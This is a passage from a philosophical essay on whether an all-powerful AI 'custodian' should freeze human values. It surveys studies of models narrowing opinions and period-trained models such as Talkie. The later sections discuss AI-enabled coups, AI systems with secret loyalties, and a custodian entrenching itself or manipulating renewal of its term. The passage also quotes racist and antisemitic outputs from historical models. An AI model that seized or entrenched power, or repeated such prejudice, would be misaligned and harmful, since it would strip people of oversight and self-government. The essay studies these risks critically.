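Qiu and colleagues also tested the idea by having GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulate 100 people with opinions on four questions from the Reddit forum Change My View, such as whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read all the opinions and announced a summary of them. The simulated people then revised their opinions based on the level of trust in the authority that the researchers had assigned them. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

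On all four questions the group ended up near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. One question was whether people should remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, as having failed her own ideals because she did not step down after her second cancer diagnosis. The group started in two opposed camps, with an overall average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to 0.9. Some simulated people changed sides completely. On the population question, some who began by warning that a smaller workforce would destroy innovation ended by saying that a well-managed decline would benefit future generations.

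Real people would probably not agree so easily. All 100 agents were copies of one model, so they shared its habits, perhaps including a readiness to agree. They also learned nothing about the world between rounds except what the authority told them. Qiu and colleagues want later simulations to add fresh evidence, because a belief is locked in only if it survives such evidence.

The paper's evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with a ChatGPT mirror site over a year. The researchers used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and their main analysis covered the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, grouping narrow ones under broader ones, and measured how far apart two concepts in users' messages typically were. A score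 of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. A score of 0.5 means roughly that the concepts in the messages all belong to one cluster of about 2,300.

If people and models were narrowing each other's ideas, users' messages should have become less varied over the year. Messages from GPT-4 users did, but the variety of moral, political and religious concepts rose in messages from people using the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been learning to make fuller use of a versatile tool, which would counteract any narrowing.

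They also looked at the dates when the site replaced one version of a model with a newer one. Most other influences on conversations change gradually, so a sudden downward bend in the trend at a switch would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches in the data. Results on the other measures were broadly similar for two of the switches but mixed for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch, where one measure suggested a rise. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result on the main measure narrowly missed significance.

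This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that people's values are settling. Two users can take opposite sides on abortion while using the same concepts, so a narrower range of topics doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of opinions. People may also stop asking odd questions once they know what a chatbot is good for. The researchers don't know whether OpenAI trained its models on these conversations; they assume only that WildChat's users resembled ChatGPT's users in general. They can't say why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots are best placed to run.

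### Teaching models to follow moral change

A model that learns its values from people at one moment will also learn their moral errors and may repeat them to its users. *ProgressGym*, an earlier project led by Qiu, was an attempt to have AI learn from the way morality changes over time. It contains 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries, the researchers further trained a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's writing. Each of the eighteen resulting models stands in for the people of its century. The researchers used 5,104 questions, including many moral dilemmas, to place each model's values on nineteen scales.

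An AI system then has to learn from these stand-ins, one century after another, in three tasks:

- **Follow:** match the values of the present century as they change.
- **Predict:** come close to the values of later centuries, having seen only the past and present.
- **Coevolve:** influence the simulated people while learning from them, without holding them back compared with what happened in history.

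The researchers compared two approaches. One retrains the AI in every century on people's current preferences. The other uses a simple or a more complex projection to extend the trend in those preferences into the future, then trains the AI on the result. They combined each approach with two standard training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a separate model of what people prefer, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the AI directly on people's choices between answers. The table gives the best score for each combination. Higher scores are better, but they can't be compared across tasks.

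| Task and training method | Current preferences | Simple projection | Complex projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow, RLHF | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Follow, DPO | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Predict, RLHF | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Predict, DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve, RLHF | 38.6 | failed | failed |
| Coevolve, DPO | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Trying to predict future preferences gave no consistent advantage. Even on the prediction task, the best score came from a system that learned only current preferences. In the two failed runs, training damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. *ProgressGym* treats all these results as exploratory and acknowledges that the simulated people reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Another limitation is that nearly all the text was in English.

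A deeper difficulty is that *ProgressGym* measures progress without assuming that history moves in any particular direction. An AI scores well on prediction by coming close to whatever people believed later. If people's values had become worse over a century, an AI would have scored well by adopting the worse values early. An AI that did well could help a custodian keep up with changes in its people's values or slightly anticipate them, but the custodian would need some other way to tell whether those values were improving or just changing.

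The simulated people also reflect modern knowledge. Meta had trained Llama 3 on modern text before the researchers added any medieval text, so even the thirteenth-century version's training data included accounts of the abolition of slavery. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that a model's earlier training cannot be undone, and that instructing it to imitate an earlier period will not fully remove its hindsight. To avoid this problem, they trained Ranke-4B, a family of models, only on texts from before fixed dates.

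### Models that know only the past

Several groups have now built such models from scratch. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained one on about 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released the largest, Talkie, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Others exist for Polish and for Classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

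These models take on the moral views of their sources without anyone programming them in. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to complete twelve sentences about disputed matters with a judgement and a reason. The subjects included married women taking paid work, women in high political office, contraception and the death penalty. The models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie answered that interracial marriage is unsuccessful because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage".

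The contrast comes partly from the method. The researchers deliberately picked contested subjects, and GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side until they required it to choose one. Eight of the twelve sentences came from old Gallup polls, so the researchers could compare Talkie's answers with those of most Americans polled. Talkie agreed with the majority on five of the eight. Someone tossing a coin would match the majority on at least five 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 or later, so some of the mismatches may reflect changes in opinion after Talkie's texts end.

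Prejudice can also appear in cruder forms. The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) learned only from texts written before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote in the style of a population study and made up contradictory numbers of foreign Jews. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice. These are single samples, and the Galicia phrase named the subject, so they show that a prompt can draw out the prejudice but not how often it would appear unprompted.

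It is also unclear whose values such a model has learned. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian reports asking Talkie a hundred times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. Asked seventy times about its age, work and home, Talkie nearly always presented itself as a man, often a Londoner, with a profession such as physician or journalist. Its makers taught it to converse partly from etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, which may explain its Victorian manner. An AI custodian that learned its values from the writing of its day would likewise learn mostly from people who could write and publish, a group that in Syracuse included few slaves.

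Yakura and colleagues did not ask about slavery, and a model trained on texts up to 1930 would be a poor test because those texts already reflect the abolitionists' victory. A better test would adapt a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, who has asked whether a model trained only on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself. The moral version would train a model only on texts from before the British abolition campaign of the 1780s and see whether it could work out that slavery should end everywhere. Success would support the hope that an AI custodian could make moral discoveries without human help.

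It would be hard to test whether a model trained only on text up to 1780 could reason its way to abolition. Most of the text that Luo and colleagues collected dates from the nineteenth century, so such a model would have far less to learn from. Its training text would also include early critics of slavery, such as Quakers, and researchers would have to tell whether the model had worked out the case against slavery itself or repeated their arguments.

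Later ideas can also get into the training data. Luo and colleagues found that their 1913 model contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. A library had dated some long-running publications by the year they began, so volumes from decades later had passed the date filter. The model revealed at most 0.6% of the later events Luo and colleagues asked about. But they warn that later social values could also have leaked in and would be much harder to detect than a date.

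### Whether talking to an AI narrows moral views

Qiu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models changed people's opinions, for example when people used them as writing partners. Such influence does not necessarily narrow people's outlook. Yakura and colleagues studied what happens when the AI's values are unfamiliar. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants first asked their model questions, then tried to predict how it would judge four of the twelve situations. After each attempt, they learned how close they had come.

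Before the conversation, both groups tended to think that people a century ago cared more about being kind, honest and good than people do now. Talking to Talkie largely removed this belief. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of how much people a century ago valued these things fell from 5.49 to 4.66 with Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 with GPT-5.5. The share who thought people value them less today than a century ago fell from 61% to 41% with Talkie, and from 54% to 50% with GPT-5.5.

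Participants who had talked to Talkie were more likely to say that they had seen the world from a new perspective. They were only slightly more likely to say that they had reconsidered their own values, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Some did draw the lesson that matters most for the argument about custody; one, for example, began to wonder which present beliefs later generations will find shocking.

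People who talked to GPT-5.5 described it as familiar, predictable and broadly in agreement with them, though some complained of a liberal bias. An AI that shares its users' values may give them little reason to question those values, even if it never argues against change. A custodian could counter this by letting its people talk with minds with very different views, including views from the past.

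The experiment cannot show how long such effects last, because the researchers measured them only minutes later. Talkie's old-fashioned values may also not account for the whole difference, since participants knew it was a historical model and it is smaller and less capable than GPT-5.5. A fairer comparison would use the second model offered on the download page for talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, which has the same design and amount of training computation as Talkie and was built for comparing old and modern models.

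### Who can revise a model's values

Present models differ from a custodian with frozen values mainly because the companies that make them can change them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and says that parts of the document will probably turn out to be mistaken. It also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude's moral judgement favours doing so, and sets a few limits that no argument should persuade Claude to cross. Under these terms, a model that made a moral discovery could argue for it, but people would decide whether to act on it.

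OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, shows how a model can depend on its users' moral views. The 2025 version tells models to describe the main positions on disputed moral questions, but to answer clearly where nearly everyone in the world agrees, for example that slavery is wrong. A model that followed the same rule in ancient Greece would have defended slavery. Relying on people's moral views in this way protects them from a model's moral mistakes, but leaves them responsible for correcting their own.

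## When fixing values in place is justified

The companies that make today's AI models can correct the models' values, but they can also make them worse. The same would be true of anyone who could change a custodian's values. Premise 5 is that the expected gain from keeping values open exceeds the risks. Someone who thinks people are more likely to lose good values than to find better ones can reject this premise, even if they don't think present values are perfect.

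### The case for lock-in

A society that can abolish slavery can also bring it back, as France did in 1802. In March 1933, with the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, the German parliament used the constitution's amendment procedure to let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's approval. The constitution allowed parliament to amend almost any provision, which gave the Nazis a legal way to end democracy.

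AI could make such takeovers easier. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists three dangers: AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to institutions, AI systems with secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and small groups with sole access to AI that could help them stage a coup. A group that took power this way could then lock in its own values, so people who refuse to fix any values in place may end up with values chosen by whoever was most willing to seize power. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. In a passage that Overcoming Bias quotes, he says that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

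Even a small yearly chance of lock-in becomes a near certainty over several thousand years, so a society can't stay open for that long unless something keeps the risk of capture extremely low.

Some disasters are also too serious to allow even once. For example, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* says many groups might want to permanently ban weapons that could cause civilisation to collapse. If each generation decided whether to keep such a ban, every generation would have to decide correctly. The paper adds that people might want to make basic human rights permanent too.

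Finally, the benefits of a good custodian are easier to foresee than the benefits of moral discovery. Billions of people would be safe and free from poverty. People who want values to stay open to change are asking them to risk this for discoveries that nobody can describe yet, and if Hanson is right about cultural drift, the changes may not be improvements. Many of those who would suffer if this went badly have not been born, so they cannot agree to the risk.

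Most of these arguments support fixing some protections, but not all of a custodian's values. For example, a custodian could ban coups permanently without permanently settling whether people may own digital minds. Only the appeal to foreseeable benefits supports fixing everything, and its strength depends on how good the resulting world would be and how likely a world where values can still change is to go wrong.

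### Two attempts to prevent amendment

People writing constitutions have faced a smaller version of this choice. In the winter of 1860–61, the US Congress was trying to stop Southern states from leaving the Union. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020), a House committee proposed a constitutional amendment in January to protect slavery, but it lacked the two-thirds support it needed. In late February, Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio introduced his own version, which would have prohibited any future amendment letting Congress abolish or interfere with a state's "domestic institutions", including slavery.

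Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from interfering with slavery in the states. The copy in the National Archives' *Two 13th Amendments* is signed by President James Buchanan and dated 2 March 1861. Two days later, in his first inaugural address, Abraham Lincoln said he had no objection to making such a guarantee "express and irrevocable". But according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, eleven Southern states seceded before enough states could ratify the amendment. The Thirteenth Amendment that the states ratified in 1865 banned slavery.

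Germany's Basic Law, its constitution since 1949, begins by declaring that human dignity is inviolable. Article 79 forbids any amendment that would affect this principle or certain others, including democracy. The drafters had seen how the Nazis used the previous constitution and wanted to protect some principles from any majority.

The makers of a custodian would be deciding whether to freeze values whose flaws they might not see. They could not rely on the kind of judgement that is easy to make now, that slavery is evil and dignity is good. Many of the Corwin Amendment's supporters were trying to prevent a civil war, which went on to kill at least 600,000 soldiers, and they needed a test that they could have applied in 1861.

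One such test is whether the people harmed by a provision can challenge it. The Corwin Amendment would have harmed about four million slaves. They could not vote, and the amendment would have closed the main legal route by which other people could free them. The German provision protects people who have complaints against the state and the elections through which they can seek change.

It also helps to ask how much harm a provision would do if its critics were right. Williams argues that even defenders of slavery should have realised they might be wrong, and should have preferred a disastrous war to an irrevocable commitment that might prove a moral catastrophe. The dignity clause can also do serious harm. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked planes, partly because doing so would violate the dignity of the innocent passengers.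 If the court was wrong, people on the ground may one day die as a result, but that would be a much smaller loss than permanent slavery.

A third difference is whether people can add to what a provision protects. The dignity clause in Germany's Basic Law sets a minimum that later generations can build on, as Germany did in 2002 when it added the protection of animals. The Corwin Amendment, by contrast, would have kept Congress from extending protection to people who lacked it.

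Widespread agreement is a less reliable test. It would have counted against the Corwin Amendment, since Americans were divided over slavery, but it would have allowed Archimedes to freeze the Greek acceptance of slavery. The other tests can also fail when people don't recognise the victims. If people regarded digital minds as tools, they would not ask whether those minds could challenge the law. A permanent rule that only humans have dignity could then entrench the mistreatment of digital minds, as the Corwin Amendment would have entrenched slavery.

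Even the strictest constitutions can be replaced or overturned by force. Article 146 of Germany's Basic Law provides for Germans to replace it with a new constitution, and the slavery that the US Constitution protected ended after a war. Nobody could overrule or defeat a sufficiently powerful AI custodian, so its makers would need much stronger reasons for fixing a value than people writing a constitution do.

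### An illustrative comparison

A toy comparison with invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best future people could achieve, suppose that freezing today's best values yields 50. Keeping values open yields 90 if people make great moral discoveries and act on them, 0 if values go badly wrong or a tyrant takes over, and 50 otherwise.

Let *p* be the chance of the good outcome and *q* the chance of the disaster. (These letters had other meanings in the inequality that summed up the five premises.) The expected value of openness is then

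90 × *p* + 0 × *q* + 50 × (1 − *p* − *q*) = 50 + 40*p* − 50*q*

Openness is better than freezing when 40*p* exceeds 50*q*. If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.2, openness is worth 56 and freezing is worth 50. If both are 0.2, openness is worth 48, so freezing is better.

People could also fix only some safeguards against disaster, such as a ban on coups and civilisation-ending weapons, and leave everything else open. The safeguards might also prevent a few good changes. Suppose they reduce *p* from 0.4 to 0.35 and *q* from 0.2 to 0.05. The result is 61.5, which is better than either freezing everything or fixing nothing.

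This result depends on the safeguards preventing many disasters and few discoveries. If they reduced *p* to 0.25 and *q* only to 0.15, the policy would be worth 52.5, less than the 56 for full openness. The results also depend on how good the frozen world is and how bad a disaster would be.

| Policy | Original numbers | Frozen world worth only 5 | Disaster worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze everything | 50 | 5 | 50 |
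| Fix nothing (*p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.2) | 56 | 38 | 36 |
| Fix nothing (*p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.2) | 48 | 21 | 28 |
| Fix only safeguards (*p* = 0.35, *q* = 0.05) | 61.5 | 34.5 | 56.5 |

The middle column is for people who agree with Moorhouse and MacAskill that a world everyone likes may achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. There is then little to lose, and the safeguards are slightly worse than full openness because they hinder discovery. The last column is for people who think a future full of suffering would be far worse than an empty one. For them, fixing nothing is a bad gamble even when success is twice as likely as disaster.

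### Freezing later

The comparison so far leaves out that people with open values can decide to freeze them later, whereas people under a custodian with frozen values can never unfreeze them. The AI researcher Wei Dai calls what they would lose "normative option value". In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai argues that preserving it is the most important task at present, because people are still very far from knowing what morality and rationality consist of.

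Being able to freeze values later can change the decision. Suppose that *p* and *q* are both 0.2, so that freezing now is worth 50 and openness is worth 48. If people can foresee half of the disasters and freeze their values in time to keep the 50, *q* falls to 0.1 and openness is worth 53. Openness is the better choice if they can catch more than one disaster in five.

To catch disasters in time, people must be able to tell them apart from discoveries. Most Americans of 1800 might have seen growing acceptance of interracial marriage as a disaster and frozen their values to stop it. False alarms of this kind would reduce *p*. A tyrant could also use the power to freeze values later.

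In an essay quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the researcher Lukas Gloor argues that leaving decisions to later generations helps most if careful, compassionate people are in charge, but that in that case most bad futures have already been avoided. He expects most future suffering to come from situations that unexpectedly pass a point of no return. If he is right, people need to keep both their options and the power to use them, which is another reason to fix some safeguards early.

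### Fixing the way values change

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could combine stability with openness by resisting all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This might need some of the same methods as freezing particular values. For example, the reset copies that could keep Archimedes' machine loyal to slavery could also keep it loyal to the results of elections.

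MacAskill calls this kind of arrangement "lock-out". He told 80,000 Hours that the US Constitution is an example, at least in its ideal form, because it fixes a process that lets people experiment and adapt. Another example would be a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. The first settlers might gain a lead that nobody could overcome, and MacAskill thinks people do not yet know how to divide up space. The ban would be a major decision, but it would leave the larger decision about how to divide up space to people who may know more.

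Under such an arrangement, a custodian would protect free speech, run honest elections and stop anyone from seizing power. It would have to obey the election results, even when they changed its own values. If voters decided to free digital minds, the custodian would have to free them even if it had regarded them as property. It would also have to refuse changes that came from fraud or manipulation, including manipulation by the custodian.

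This would preserve the link between moral discovery and power, which frozen values break. Its weakness is that the makers have to decide which sources of change count. If Archimedes' machine obeyed a vote of the citizens, the slaves would still depend on their owners to free them. Both this procedure and coherent extrapolated volition would need a way for the people they exclude to gain a voice.

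The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also doubted that a group with a permanent monopoly on power would maintain an open, liberal process, because it could end that process whenever it liked. A custodian might be more reliable than a human ruler if its makers had managed to give it a lasting commitment to the process. But if they had failed, the voters would have no way to enforce their decision.

### The long reflection

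Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity spend a long time working out its values before making irreversible choices. In Ord's version, people first reduce the risk of destroying themselves or their potential to a very low level. They then reflect, and only afterwards set out to achieve the best future they can. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) reports proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years.

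MacAskill argues that even ten thousand years would be a short time to spend deciding what to do if civilisation might last for billions. Spending ten thousand years out of a billion is like spending seven hours of an eighty-year life deciding what to do with the rest. In the interviews that MichaelA collects, MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating what is valuable. AI systems would supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people would make the judgements, at least at first. Although he is sympathetic to moral realism, he thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

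A custodian would therefore have to prevent wars and extinction, stop anyone from taking an irreversible step, and help people think without making up their minds for them. It would hold enormous power for thousands of years but would have to leave the most important decisions to people. At the end, it would have to act on their conclusions or give up its power so that they could do so themselves.

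Hanson thinks that a long reflection would require a stifling world government. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes him as saying that many small choices can add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the reflection might last forever.

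Under custody, a world government would already exist, so a long reflection would not require creating one. The reflection might still never end, and this danger may be greater under custody because a custodian could enforce the rules indefinitely. If people never agreed on their values, the custodian could keep the world waiting permanently without anyone having chosen that outcome. One remedy would be to lower the required level of agreement over time, for example from nine-tenths of the population in the first century to a simple majority in the tenth.

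A commenter on Hanson's argument replies that the rules need only ban changes that are irreversible in principle, which would leave people much freer to make changes that are very hard to reverse. But another commenter notes that, with enough effort and coordination, people might reverse almost anything except extinction. The custodian would have to decide how hard a change must be to reverse before it counts as irreversible, and that decision would shape the whole period.

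A long reflection might also begin too late to serve its purpose. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Long reflection* reports the objection that nearly eliminating existential risk would first require large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and human enhancement, which people were supposed to postpone. Appointing a custodian is an especially clear example, because people would give up final power before doing the reflection that might help them decide whether to do so.

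People might also think less well in such a protected world. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war and commerce have rewarded people who understood reality. Without these tests, ideas could spread because they were enjoyable to believe or made doubters look bad. If growth also stopped, people could gain only at one another's expense, and would use moral arguments to do so. The essay accepts that a long reflection might not require an end to growth, but treats ending growth as a natural interpretation of the proposal.

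The history of slavery gives only limited support to this objection. Slavery survived thousands of years of war and trade, so those pressures do not reliably expose moral errors. But practical experience did help. For example, freed people's disputes with their employers showed what free labour required. A custodian could preserve that kind of test by letting communities try different ways of living and letting people move between them. The urgency that drives campaigners would be harder to replace. A commenter on the essay suggests that people who see no urgent wrongs around them may be less likely to devote their lives to a moral cause.

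*The Long (Self-)Correction* raises the more basic objection that people may be too flawed for extra time to be enough. They have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and do not realise how bad. More thinking, even with help from sincere and well-aligned AI, might therefore leave them confident in the wrong answer. This is a reason to doubt that *p* is high, but also a reason not to freeze the values that such flawed people hold now.

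### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A long reflection would be one version. MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life.

MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias usually look terrible to later generations. Others prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this won't be enough if very powerful AI creates many huge problems at once, because people will need some way to decide which matter most.

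A society in viatopia would have things that are useful whatever its people eventually want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win. Goods that serve almost any goal are a sensible basis for a temporary arrangement among people who disagree about ultimate values.

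A custodian following this proposal would supply safety and wealth without steering people towards a particular ideal. Before making any major decision, it would have to work out which later choices that decision would rule out. For example, it might let people experiment with new kinds of digital mind but stop anyone from creating so many that nobody could later change how society treated these minds.

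It is less clear that viatopia is compatible with an AI custodian at all. In the interview highlights *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill says that any single actor with total power would probably have mistaken moral views, even after reflection. He thinks people reflect better when they have to deal with others as equals, and that those who reach supreme power are often cruel. An AI could become custodian without being ruthless, but it would still have no equals to challenge it.

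One answer is to divide custody among several AI systems and limit their shared authority to keeping the peace and protecting the process of revision. But dividing power could bring back some of the conflict that custody was meant to end. MacAskill disagrees with the case for concentrating power during a dangerous period, though he accepts that it is not unreasonable.

Viatopia also leaves open how much to fix in place. MacAskill calls his list of conditions provisional, and one of them is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the others. People would still have to decide which institutions deserve that protection and who may change them.

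### Commitments that expire

Another way to limit the harm from a mistaken policy is to give the policy an end date. Williams criticises the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution for banning alcohol instead of just giving Congress the power to regulate it. Later politicians, having seen Prohibition in operation, would have known more about its effects, but they could not end it without the supermajority needed for another amendment. Williams recommends sunset clauses, which end a policy unless people choose to keep it after living with it long enough to judge it.

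Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends similar expiry clauses for any major new law or institution created around the time very powerful AI arrives. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". The period before expiry could also depend on how much computation AI systems had done, since they might fit decades of change into a few years. Forethought considers such limits especially useful where people do not yet know enough to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space.

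Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. Countries created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. Forethought says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

The original US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited any amendment of that rule until then. Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed it. The temporary rule did terrible harm, but a permanent one could have done far more.

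A custodian with a twenty-year term would have to keep people able to govern themselves, train them to run essential systems and give them a way to remove it. If it only announced an election in its final year, people might renew its term simply because they could not manage without it. It would also have to avoid using each term to make the next more certain, which is how a ruler reaches lock-in escape velocity. And if people had relied on its advice for twenty years, their votes might partly repeat its opinions.

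Sunset clauses endanger some protections. Under Jefferson's rule, the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery would have expired in 1884, seven years after the last federal troops stopped protecting Reconstruction governments in the South. Supporters would have had to get it ratified again when many white Southerners were already using violence to keep black people from voting.

It therefore makes sense to treat powers and protections differently. A custodian's powers could lapse unless people renewed them, while basic protections could continue unless people repealed them through a slow and demanding process. People can usually grant a power again if it lapses by mistake, but those who lose a protection that way may also lose the ability to campaign for its return.

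The distinction is hardest to apply to digital minds. If people had mistakenly given moral standing to mere objects, temporary rights would let them correct the mistake. But if the minds did matter morally, taking away their rights after twenty years would be a grave wrong. A permanent grant of voting rights could also be hard to correct if digital minds multiplied quickly. Protection from cruelty might therefore deserve a more lasting commitment than a particular system of voting.

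### Whether any safeguard is neutral

All these proposals fix some values, even if only temporarily. Free speech conflicts with the belief that the state should punish blasphemy. A ban on settling space prevents much good if every additional happy life makes the world better. Even preventing extinction is controversial among people who think the future may contain more suffering than happiness.

Protections that seem simple also need interpretation. In 1975 Germany's constitutional court relied partly on human dignity when it struck down a law allowing abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. People who think a foetus has the same right to life as an adult may see the ruling as exactly what a dignity clause should produce, while others may see it as a serious wrong to women. A custodian permanently committed to dignity would have to choose an interpretation or let people keep revising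 it.

Hanson's criticism applies to the safeguards as well as the long reflection. MacAskill has suggested that international rules might have to keep any one country from growing populous enough to dominate the rest. In his Overcoming Bias review, Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to limit competition between countries could itself lock in values. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that such a population limit might force a popular country to close its borders, and asks how anyone could enforce it against natural population growth without atrocities.

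These objections weigh heavily against broad safeguards, but they do not rule out all safeguards. Fixing nothing also favours some values, because it gives an advantage to whoever is best at seizing power. A safeguard is easier to justify if it prevents an irreversible disaster, does little harm if its supporters are wrong and leaves its critics free to argue for changing it. A ban on weapons that could end civilisation meets these conditions much better than a limit on how many people may live in a country.

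If Archimedes's machine had guaranteed that nobody could enslave a citizen, he might have thought he was fixing only a minimal safeguard in place. The guarantee would have protected something valuable, and few later Syracusans would have wanted to repeal it. But it could have helped the slaves only if the machine let people change who counted as a citizen.
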